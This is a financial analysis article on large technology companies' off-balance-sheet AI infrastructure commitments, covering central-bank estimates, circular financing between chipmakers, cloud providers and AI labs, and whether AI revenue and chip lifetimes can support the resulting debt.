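Earlier, in July 2026, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei estimated that five companies had $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet liabilities, an eightfold rise in about four years. Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* reports that Nikkei used the companies' financial statements and attributed most of the increase to data-centre leases, AI chips and servers.

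| | ECB | Federal Reserve | Nikkei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | More than $4 trillion | More than $3 trillion | $1.65 trillion |
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic | The same without Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| What it includes | Total off-balance-sheet commitments | Unstarted leases, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | Long-term commitments, largely for AI infrastructure |
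| Date of the data | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Statements available by July 2026 |
| Recorded obligations, for comparison | Smaller than the commitments | About $800 billion of debt | $1.35 trillion of debt |

The Fed released its report on Friday 13 November, five days before the ECB's Review. Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026) is timestamped that afternoon, and EconoTimes gives the same date. A Chinese report on the ECB's warning, published by CFi.CN, also dates the Fed's report to the previous Friday. Lichtenberg wrote that the ECB's count came a day after the Fed's, which fits the date of his own article about the Fed, 17 November. By then Barr had cited the figure in a speech in Milan.

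The ECB and Fed used data from about the same time, yet the ECB's total is higher by about $0.9 trillion or more, so the totals in the table do not show commitments growing from $1.65 trillion in July to $4 trillion in November. Anthropic is the only company that the ECB counted and the Fed did not, and it would need about $900 billion in commitments to explain the whole gap. Lichtenberg points out that the central banks also used different methods, so part of the gap may come from contracts that only the ECB included.

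Nikkei's total is about $1.5 trillion below the Fed's, partly because it leaves out Broadcom and Nvidia, which has $279 billion of supply contracts. The rest of the gap is probably due to Nikkei using earlier financial statements and counting fewer types of contracts.

Nikkei and the Fed must also define debt differently. Nikkei found $1.35 trillion at five companies, but the Fed found only about $800 billion at seven, including the same five. Nikkei's figure must include obligations that the Fed leaves out, perhaps the leases that companies already record on their balance sheets. Off-balance-sheet commitments exceed debt in both sets of figures, but they are about 1.2 times as large in Nikkei's and nearly four times as large in the Fed's.

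In all three counts, the unrecorded commitments are larger than the recorded debt. An error in one institution's method is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the counts are not independent because they rely on many of the same companies' accounts.

### How much of it resembles debt

Lichtenberg notes that the Fed warned its figures were "not directly comparable" with debt because they are undiscounted. A payment due in 15 years counts as much as one due next month. At 6% interest, a company could cover a $1 billion payment in 15 years by setting aside about $417 million today. Bonds and loans appear on a balance sheet at roughly what the company borrowed, without the interest it will pay later. The figures for unstarted leases include the equivalent of that interest, since rent has to cover the developer's borrowing costs.

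Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value". A company may expect to pay the full amount of a lease or firm order, but it would pay the full amount of a guarantee only in the worst case. The combined total is therefore useful as an upper limit on payments but a poor guide to what companies are likely to pay.

A company that pays for an order gets something in return, whereas one that repays a bond does not, because it has already spent the money it borrowed. If a company promises $10 billion for chips and they are worth only $6 billion when they arrive because demand for AI has fallen, it loses $4 billion. Even a bad outcome for AI would therefore cost the eight companies much less than $4 trillion, though they would still have to find the cash for chips they did not need.

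They might also avoid some of the payments, since a buyer can sometimes cancel an order for a fee, delay it, or sell the capacity to another company. Demand for computing power was strong in 2026, so a tenant with a spare data centre could probably find someone to take it over. That would be far harder if many companies discovered at the same time that they had ordered too much, which is the situation that worries the ECB.

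Adding up commitments along a supply chain can count the same spending more than once. Suppose an AI lab commits to buying $10 billion of computing power from a cloud company. To supply it, the cloud company signs a $3 billion lease and orders $5 billion of chips, and the chip designer orders $2 billion of components. These commitments total $20 billion, though the lab's $10 billion is enough to pay for all the others. The ECB's count is more prone to this problem than the Fed's because it includes Anthropic, which buys from Amazon, Alphabet and Broadcom. Some of these suppliers have also invested in Anthropic, which links the commitments more closely.

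The overlap matters less if the lab fails. The cloud company never receives the lab's $10 billion but still owes $8 billion for its lease and chips, and the chip designer still owes $2 billion for components, because each commitment is a separate contract with a separate creditor. The $20 billion total overstates what the companies will spend, but it includes every payment that someone could fail to make.

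In other ways, the estimates understate the AI industry's total commitments, because none of them includes OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of computing power, or developers such as SB Energy. At the Ohio campus, only Nvidia's guarantee could count towards the Fed's total, and Nvidia signed it too late for the mid-2026 figures. OpenAI's rent and the cost of the buildings and power plants are not commitments of the seven companies.

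The ECB nevertheless calls the promises "debt-like in economic terms" because others have already borrowed against them. In the example of the 15-year lease, the developer has borrowed $8 billion that it can repay only if the cloud company pays its rent. If the rent stops, the lenders lose money much as they would if they had lent to the cloud company directly, so it makes little difference to a central bank which company's balance sheet the loan is on.

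This argument is strongest for leases, because the payments are fixed, they last for many years, and a lender often depends on them. It is weaker for purchase contracts, which make up most of the Fed's total. Some of these help a supplier borrow for a new power plant or factory, but others are large orders of the kind manufacturers have always placed. Building data centres doesn't make Alphabet's content contracts debt-like, for instance. Guarantees behave like debt only in bad times, when the guarantor is least able to pay.

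On this reading, the part of the $4 trillion that most closely resembles debt is closer to $1 trillion than to $4 trillion, and smaller still after discounting. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies can tell how many suppliers have borrowed against their orders. The ECB's main point still holds, because the leases alone are large compared with the debt that the companies record. The Fed similarly wrote that the largest technology firms' exposure "may be substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities", in a passage that Cape Fear quotes and agrees with.

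### How the commitments reach the balance sheet

If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects that the full debt behind the build-out "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets". The companies would then look more indebted, and their credit ratings would suffer. Data-centre leases would be added over several years, unlike the $49 billion of assets that Citigroup moved onto its books at once from its off-balance-sheet vehicles in 2007.

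Most of the leases will reach the balance sheet however much AI earns, because a company records each lease when the building opens. If a company signs five leases like the one in the example and the data centres open one a year, then before the first opening it has promised $75 billion of rent and recorded none of it. Just after the fifth opening, it has paid $10 billion and has $65 billion left to pay, but its recorded lease liability has risen to about $44 billion. The recorded liability rises over these years even though the company signs no new leases and the rent it still has to pay falls.

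If AI is profitable by then, the company's earnings and equity will probably have grown along with its liabilities, and lenders may not mind. If earnings disappoint, the company will take on the same liabilities with less income to cover them. Even if it stopped signing leases at the first sign of trouble, its recorded leverage would still rise for years.

Companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts. Moody's was publishing totals for leases that had not yet started months before the ECB's warning, and an analyst can add them to a company's debt. It is harder to work out who has lent against each lease, and on what terms. Barr argued that such opacity can make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". If investors can't tell which lenders depend on a struggling tenant, they may sell the bonds of all the lenders.

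A guarantee can become a balance-sheet liability suddenly. Meta has recorded no liability for its guarantee on Hyperion because it does not expect to pay. If it decided to leave when data centres were selling cheaply, a payment could become probable within a single quarter, and Meta would have to record a liability of up to $28 billion.

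## Circular financing between chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs

Some customers whose purchase contracts are counted in the ECB's $4 trillion figure received part of their funding from their suppliers. In this arrangement, known as circular financing, a supplier may buy shares in its customer, lend it money or provide a guarantee, and the money may pass through other companies before returning to the supplier. For example, Nvidia might invest in an AI lab that rents computing power from Microsoft, which buys Nvidia chips to provide it.

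The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned about such deals in June 2026, five months before the ECB did. It said that companies often disclose the terms poorly and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender (Quartz, 2026).

Ordinary trade credit also lets a customer buy before it has the money. A wholesaler might give a shop 60 days to pay for a delivery of coats, so that the shop can pay from its sales. The wholesaler learns within two months whether the coats sold. A chipmaker that buys shares in a lab may wait years to find out if there is demand for the lab's products, and the lab never has to repay the investment.

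Owning part of a customer isn't always circular. A steelmaker might own 5% of a carmaker that could easily pay for its steel without the steelmaker's money. The investment is circular if the customer needs the money for its purchases, or gets it only by agreeing to buy. In many AI deals, the supplier invests both to support its own sales and to own part of a promising company. Control seems to matter little, at least at Anthropic, which wrote in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a public share sale, that its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

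Fraud requires deception, such as recording a sale of goods that never left the warehouse or hiding a promise to refund the buyer. A circular deal can be legal and public, with real chips delivered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is examining Nvidia's accounting, but it is unclear which issues it is looking at. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarises press reports that point to a change in how Nvidia breaks down its revenue by country, not to its investments in customers. The investigation is at an early stage and may not lead to charges.

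### A $10 billion example

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make.

| Step | Chipmaker's cash | What the chipmaker reports |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the shares | −$10bn | A stake worth $10bn |
| It sells the chips to the lab | +$10bn | $10bn of revenue |
| It pays for making the chips | −$3bn | $3bn of costs |
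| Result | −$3bn | $7bn of gross profit and a $10bn stake |

The chipmaker reports a $7 billion profit but has $3 billion less cash than before. In effect, it has swapped chips for shares, so what it really earned depends on the shares:

profit = value of the stake − $3 billion

The chipmaker has made $7 billion if its stake is worth the $10 billion it paid, broken even if the stake is worth $3 billion, and lost $3 billion if the lab fails. But it would record that loss later, as a loss on investments, and the $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit would stay in the earlier accounts, so someone who looked only at sales and profit margins would miss the loss.

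The example is close to Nvidia's actual costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so $10 billion of sales costs it about $2.5 billion. Stakes in customers are therefore cheap for Nvidia only if it could not have sold the same chips to someone else for cash. When chips are scarce, it gives up $10 billion of other sales to get the stake, so the deal changes who gets the chips but doesn't increase total revenue. The investment creates extra sales only when Nvidia lacks other buyers, which is also when the stake is most likely to lose value. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an analyst who warned that Nvidia is "double exposed" if the boom slows.

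### Money paid and money promised

The largest figures in these deals are often for money that nobody has paid. In 2025, Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Futuriom's *NVIDIA Slams AI Bubble Talk, Market Talks Back* (2025) lists the deal among the industry's circular arrangements. Nvidia told investors that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, which would use about as much power as ten large nuclear reactors produce. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia instead.

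Nvidia nevertheless spent $17.5 billion in cash on privately held securities in the year to January 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). According to Osmonbekov, it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the next nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier.

One of those companies is CoreWeave, which buys its AI chips from Nvidia. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. It has also agreed to pay, until 2032, for any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. But CoreWeave might have bought Nvidia's chips without this support. All its AI chips are Nvidia's because its contracts with customers require it, according to its annual report, quoted in *NVIDIA, The Fourth House*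 by Cape Fear Advisors.

Microsoft's main arrangement is with OpenAI. By September 2025, it had invested $11.6 billion of the $13 billion it had promised the lab. In October 2025, the two companies announced that OpenAI would buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Anthropic's deals are easier to examine because it had to disclose them before its planned IPO. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). The information on Microsoft's offer comes from Fortune (2025).

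| Supplier | Paid to Anthropic | Further money on offer | Minimum that Anthropic must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18bn by June 2026 | Up to $15bn | $110.0bn, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | About $10bn under a March 2026 agreement, plus earlier investments | Up to $20bn | $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Holds shares, amount unclear | Up to $5bn, as announced in November 2025 | $44.9bn, November 2026 to June 2033 |

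Anthropic owes these minimums, which total $276.2 billion, even if it doesn't use the computing power. However, it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. If the three suppliers paid everything in the table, they would have given Anthropic about $68 billion, a quarter of what it must spend with them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

Amazon's offer is the most plainly circular of the three because it releases the $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements. Google's offer depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. Google can delay payments tied to the revenue targets, so its support could weaken just when Anthropic's sales disappoint. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's offer by the end of June. Under the November 2025 announcement, Nvidia was to invest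 up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed at the time to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft.

Broadcom leases AI equipment to Anthropic and offers to lend it $42 billion, through notes, to cover the payments, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the loan instead of paying in cash. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion this way and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion.

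According to Sean, Anthropic has signed deals for a total of $895.4 billion of computing power and infrastructure. That is close to the roughly $900 billion gap between the ECB's and the Fed's counts of off-balance-sheet commitments, so Anthropic's deals could explain most of the gap, although the ECB used data from a few months earlier. Some of the $895.4 billion can be cancelled. Zinner describes a deal worth up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX, that either side can end at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

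### Profits from revaluing shares

A supplier that owns part of a customer can also report a profit without selling that customer anything. When a private company sells new shares at a higher price, US accounting rules generally require investors who hold similar shares to raise the value of theirs and record the increase as income. As Lichtenberg notes, a footnote in Box 3 attributes "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon to their stakes in Anthropic.

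Alphabet recorded a gain of $36.9 billion on its shareholdings in the first quarter of 2026, more than triple its previous record, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter, it recorded a gain of $99 billion. After tax, the second-quarter gain added $77.1 billion to Alphabet's profit and accounted for $6.26 of its $9.11 in earnings per share, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Those figures imply a total profit of about $112 billion, of which about $35 billion came from other sources.

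Most of the $99 billion gain came from Anthropic and SpaceX together, and Alphabet did not report separate figures for them. SpaceX listed its shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, up from $400 billion as a private company. Alphabet owned about 6% of SpaceX at the end of 2025. A stake of that size would have gained about $80 billion from the full rise, though Alphabet had probably recorded part of that gain earlier.

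Amazon's gains are easier to link to Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a passage, evidently from Amazon's accounts, that reports upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion to Amazon's Anthropic preferred shares in the second quarter. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the adjustment was only $39 million in the third quarter, when there was no new funding round to set a price. On 30 September, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, about 13 times the $18 billion it had paid. The position consisted of $92.5 billion in preferred shares and $146.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon excludes changes in the notes' value from its profit until the notes convert.

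These valuations depend partly on judgement. Anthropic, which records the same notes as a liability, valued them at $130.5 billion on the same day, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. When the notes rise in value, Anthropic has to record a loss, even though it pays nothing. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing the notes and similar instruments.

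Fortune pointed out in April that investors such as Amazon can influence the value of their own stakes by doing more business with Anthropic. But Amazon supplied only $5 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in its latest funding round, so it could hardly have set the price alone. The more serious problem is that gains on such stakes bring in no cash and can reverse. If Anthropic's value halved, Amazon could have to write down its preferred shares by about $46 billion, perhaps while also losing orders from Anthropic.

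### How much demand is circular?

The ECB objects mainly to these deals' effect on forecasts. It argues that a company's reported demand is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions", as Lichtenberg quotes it. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, which agrees to buy $20 billion of computing power over five years. The cloud company adds $20 billion to its backlog of unfulfilled contracts and orders $8 billion of chips. The chipmaker then raises its sales forecast. Without the $5 billion, the lab might have signed a smaller contract or none at all, but nobody can observe what it would have done.

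Incomplete disclosure also makes it harder to remove circular sales from a forecast, because an analyst must first work out who the customer is. Cape Fear compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 business relationships, of which both sides named only four. Alphabet's filings refer to a $20 billion commitment to "a private company".

Critics say Nvidia's support for its customers raises doubts about how much demand is real, according to Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied in August that the investments would bring "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low". His reply mainly defends the stakes as investments. A better test of demand is whether the labs could pay for their computing power without their suppliers' money.

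Anthropic can now pay for its computing out of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 58% of its $16.96 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2025, it had spent about twice its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Most of the money from investors, including Amazon and Google, was therefore still in Anthropic's accounts, and on balance very little of it had gone back to suppliers as payment for computing power.

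Some of Anthropic's revenue, however, comes from customers connected to it. Cloud providers' marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Most of the buyers there are presumably other businesses, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts above $1 million a year. That shows a broad customer base, but the count alone establishes only that these contracts are worth more than $1 billion a year in total.

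The case against the ECB's claim is fairly strong for Anthropic's past purchases and weaker for its future ones. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than its annualised third-quarter revenue. It could cover that with its cash, but meeting its later commitments depends on much higher sales. Suppliers already count these commitments in their backlogs, and the suppliers' money makes it easier for Anthropic to sign them. Anthropic's accounts also can't be used to judge the claim for OpenAI, whose promises to use data centres helped Oracle and CoreWeave borrow.

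Circular deals account for only a small part of current sales at most of the large suppliers. Cape Fear calculated that Anthropic's commitments, spread evenly over the years, equal 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 4.1% of Alphabet's. The deals make up a larger share of expected sales. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment is about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, according to Sean. Broadcom depends far more on Anthropic, whose yearly commitments equal 39% of Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom also lends Anthropic the money to pay its rent.

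Nvidia sold $212 billion of products in the second and third quarters of its financial year. If it sold at least $57 billion in the first quarter, as it had two quarters earlier, its nine-month total would be at least $269 billion. The $58.1 billion it spent on shares in other companies would equal at most 22% of that. The amount that returned to Nvidia as sales must be smaller, because those companies also spend money on staff, buildings and other suppliers' products.

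An investment can support sales worth more than the investment itself. If Nvidia puts $2 billion into a cloud company and lenders provide another $8 billion for chips, Nvidia has helped create $10 billion of demand. This effect seems limited, because hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's third-quarter sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and they can mostly pay with their own cash or borrowing. However, some of those chips serve labs that Nvidia has funded, so even the hyperscalers' orders depend partly on Nvidia's investments.

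Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same quarter, so it could lose more if circular deals have led it to overestimate demand.

### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent and Nortel, two North American makers of telecoms equipment, similarly lent money in the late 1990s to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy their equipment. By late 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion of financing, nearly a quarter of its annual sales, and Nortel had promised roughly $3 billion.

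In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a company that connected offices to the internet by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, as the telecoms boom collapsed, and owed Lucent about $700 million. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that financial year for loans and bills that customers might not pay. Nortel also lost money on customer loans, but those losses were a small part of the roughly $27 billion it lost in 2001. Much of that total came from writing down the value of companies it had bought.

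Relative to sales, Nvidia's exposure may be larger than Lucent's was. The $58.1 billion of shares and the guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus total about $163 billion, or 35% of a year's sales at the latest quarterly rate. But Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in that quarter, so its exposure equals about two and a half quarters of profit. Lucent's promises to customers were almost seven times its 2000 profit of about $1.2 billion. Nvidia could therefore absorb far larger losses, although its profits would also shrink if AI customers stopped buying.

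The risk also depends on whether a supplier lends money to its customer or buys its shares. Winstar had to repay its loans, and when it couldn't, it went bankrupt and stopped buying equipment. A lab that has sold shares to Nvidia doesn't have to repay the money, so it has more time to recover from a bad year. If it doesn't recover, Nvidia's shareholders bear the loss. Broadcom's notes are closer to Lucent's loans to Winstar. If Anthropic ran out of money, Broadcom could lose both the future rent on its equipment and the money it had lent Anthropic to pay earlier rent.

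## Whether AI earnings can repay the debt

Broadcom's loans to Anthropic are safe as long as Anthropic's customers spend enough, and the same is true of many other debts funding the build-out. Nobody knows what customers will spend in 2030, but the size of the commitments gives a rough idea of how much they would need to spend.

### How much income the commitments require

Paying off the ECB's $4 trillion in equal yearly amounts would cost the companies $400 billion a year over 10 years or $267 billion a year over 15. This assumes they sign no new contracts and cancel none. These figures include no separate interest, because the rents already cover the developers' borrowing costs and ordinary orders don't carry interest.

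AI revenue is well below that. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue times twelve, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's revenue is less certain. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the two labs' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. Anthropic's annualised revenue averaged about $68 billion in the third quarter and was probably lower in July, because the company was growing. That leaves at least $32 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI hasn't shrunk since, the two labs were earning at least $113 billion a year by the end of October.

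AI labs can spend only part of their revenue on data centres and chips, because they have other costs. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If that share held across the industry, customers would have to spend about $690 billion a year on AI to cover payments of $400 billion.

The hyperscalers' total cash flow is much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together generated about $184 billion in operating cash flow in the third quarter, an annual rate of $736 billion.

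| | Paid over 10 years | Paid over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments on $4 trillion | $400bn | $267bn |
| As a multiple of the two labs' revenue (at least $113bn) | up to 3.5 | up to 2.4 |
| AI revenue needed if 58% goes on computing | $690bn | $460bn |
| As a share of the four hyperscalers' operating cash flow ($736bn) | 54% | 36% |

AI revenue would have to grow four- to sixfold to support the commitments by itself. But the four hyperscalers could also pay with revenue from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. $400 billion is also much less than the $720–740 billion they already plan to invest in 2026.

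The revenue target is too high in some respects, because the $4 trillion counts some payments twice and the labs' revenue leaves out what hyperscalers earn from AI in their own products, such as better-targeted advertising at Meta. But assuming equal payments understates how much is due early. If the companies pay for their purchase contracts over five years and their leases over 15, Cape Fear's breakdown of the Fed's smaller total implies that they would owe about $460 billion a year for the first five years, even without Anthropic's commitments.

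Anthropic has no older business to support it. EconoTimes reports that its commitments had reached $900.9 billion by its November filing, and that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is about $106 billion a year, more than its annual revenue at the October rate. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $183 billion a year, or 2.3 times the October rate. It would need less if it exercised its rights to cancel some of the contracts.

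### Growth so far

Anthropic's recent growth makes those sums look less out of reach. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That was more than its revenue for the first half of the year, which *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports as $16.3 billion, citing the company's prospectus. If the two labs' combined revenue doubled every year from $113 billion, it would pass $690 billion in under three years.

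Forecasters have mostly been too cautious. Todd compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, were among the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the labs passed that mark by July. That is a good reason to doubt claims that $690 billion is impossible. But Todd also found that company leaders, who sign the leases, had been slightly too optimistic.

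Anthropic can't keep growing at this pace for long, because another twelvefold rise would take its revenue run rate from $81 billion to nearly $1 trillion in a year. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of a slowdown. Anthropic's costs matter more to a lender. MarketWatch reports in *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) that the computing bill erased the company's profit in the third quarter.

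Cloud companies can also point to their backlogs of signed contracts. Amazon's is roughly $580 billion, judging by Anthropic's share of it. A backlog is better evidence than a forecast because customers have promised to pay, but they may not be able to. An AI lab's ability to pay depends on its future sales.

The strongest evidence that the debt can be repaid is the growth in the hyperscalers' earnings. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) reports that their debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA has grown by $323 billion. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (a charge like depreciation, for assets such as patents). The extra debt therefore equals little more than one year of the extra earnings, which most lenders would find comfortable.

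EBITDA is a flawed measure here because it leaves out the cost of equipment wearing out, and the companies are borrowing to buy equipment. A firm that rents out $10 billion of chips for $3 billion a year, after running costs, reports $3 billion of annual EBITDA whether the chips last three years or ten. In total, it would lose $1 billion if they lasted three years and make $20 billion if they lasted ten.

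Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, cites a projection that hyperscalers' EBITDA will grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling it. But he expects their free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive only by 2029. Invesco's funds may hold these companies' bonds, so he has some incentive to be optimistic, but his timing matches S&P's. Lenders will have to provide more money for about two years before they can see whether the forecast was right.

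The ECB's phrase "very ambitious earnings expectations" refers to share prices. Lenders can be repaid even if earnings fall well short of those expectations, because shareholders take the first losses. But if a weaker borrower planned to repay its loans by selling shares, shareholders' disappointment can threaten repayment within months. The ECB's overview warns that sentiment could shift in response to news about "the rate and form of AI adoption", so AI could spread quickly and still disappoint investors if customers used it in ways that earned its suppliers little.

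### What falling prices do to revenue

Customers might, for example, switch to cheap models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

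Revenue is price times quantity, so it can rise or fall when the price drops. If the price falls 13-fold and customers buy 20 times as much, revenue rises by 54%. If they buy only five times as much, it falls by 62%. Economists call demand elastic in the first case and inelastic in the second. Demand for AI could be elastic for a long time, because a task that isn't worth automating for $10 may be well worth it for 80 cents. But once a company has automated its customer service, further price cuts give it little reason to buy more AI for that work.

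The reason the price fell also matters to the owner of a data centre. Suppose a centre takes in $1.3 million a day by answering 10 million questions at 13 cents each, and the price then drops to one cent.

- If better software caused the drop, the same chips might now answer 130 million questions. The centre still takes in $1.3 million a day if it can find that many. If demand only triples, it takes in $300,000 and most of its chips sit idle.
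- If a new generation of chips caused the drop, the old centre can still answer only 10 million questions a day. It takes in $100,000, however strong demand is.

In both cases the loan payments stay the same, since the borrower agreed to them in dollars and not in questions answered.

So far, total revenue has gone up. Anthropic's grew about twelvefold in a year, while the cost of a fixed level of ability fell about as steeply. One reason is that many customers pay for the newest models, which can do work that older ones couldn't, and Epoch AI's figure doesn't measure the price of those. The labs can keep charging high prices as long as the best model is worth much more than last year's. They lose that advantage once a cheap model is good enough for most jobs, and this is the kind of competition that worries the ECB. Anthropic's revenue is good evidence that this had not happened by late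 2026, but its cloud contracts run until 2036.

### Loans that outlast the chips

According to Lichtenberg, Box 3 of the Review also lists loans that outlast the assets they financed as a resemblance to 2008. Suppose, for example, that a company borrows $35 million to buy AI chips. It depreciates the chips in a straight line over five years, deducting $7 million each year. It repays the loan over seven years, at $5 million a year plus interest.

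| End of year | Value of the chips in the accounts | Loan still owed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28m | $30m | $2m |
| 2 | $21m | $25m | $4m |
| 3 | $14m | $20m | $6m |
| 4 | $7m | $15m | $8m |
| 5 | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| 6 | $0 | $5m | $5m |
| 7 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After four years, the company still owes 43% of the loan, but it values the chips at only 20% of what they cost. If it paid the same total every year, as with a mortgage, it would repay less of the loan early on and, at 8% interest, still owe about half of it after four years.

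The shortfall in the accounts does no harm by itself, because the company repays the loan from what the chips earn, not from their accounting value. Suppose the chips earn $14 million after running costs in the first year, and interest on the loan is 8%. If rental prices then fall 15% a year, earnings cover the payments until the last year, when the early surplus easily makes up a small gap. If prices fall 30% a year, earnings are lower than the payments from the third year on. The company can then keep up with payments until the final year, but only if it has saved all the surplus from the first two. If it has paid that money to shareholders or spent it on more chips, it may default with more than half of the loan outstanding.

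Brill writes that lenders increasingly want borrowers to repay faster, prefer finished projects to ones under construction, and ask for stronger lease terms and more collateral. A long contract with a solvent customer also removes much of the repayment risk, because the customer pays the agreed price even if rental prices collapse.

Buildings last much longer than chips, so the mismatch for them is that a tenant may leave while the building is still usable. Data-centre leases in the US used to run for 10 to 15 years, as Moody's explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), but AI tenants now want shorter ones.

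### How long chips earn money

Alphabet assumes that a server lasts six years, but some other companies use shorter estimates. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years. That month, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

These choices have a large effect on profit. A company that buys $60 billion of servers deducts $10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years, and $20 billion if it expects three. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against subprime mortgages, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were overestimating the life of their chips. He calculated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The accounting doesn't change how much cash a company has, but if Burry is right, these companies will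 have to replace their chips sooner than they assumed, probably with more borrowed money.

Chips rarely wear out that fast, so the disagreement is about when they stop being worth running. Data centres have a limited supply of electricity, so if a new chip does four times as much work per unit of power, an owner can earn more by replacing an old chip that still works. Owners have less reason to do this when new chips are scarce or there is power to spare. They then keep old chips running as long as the chips earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost.

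There is decent evidence that old chips have stayed useful. Michael Intrator, the chief executive of CoreWeave, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. He added that when a contract for a batch of newer H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. Amin Vahdat, who runs AI infrastructure at Google, said in late 2025 that the company was still fully using seven- and eight-year-old AI chips. Both companies have an interest in long chip lifetimes, especially CoreWeave, which borrows against its chips, but it would be hard to hide an empty data centre from lenders for long.

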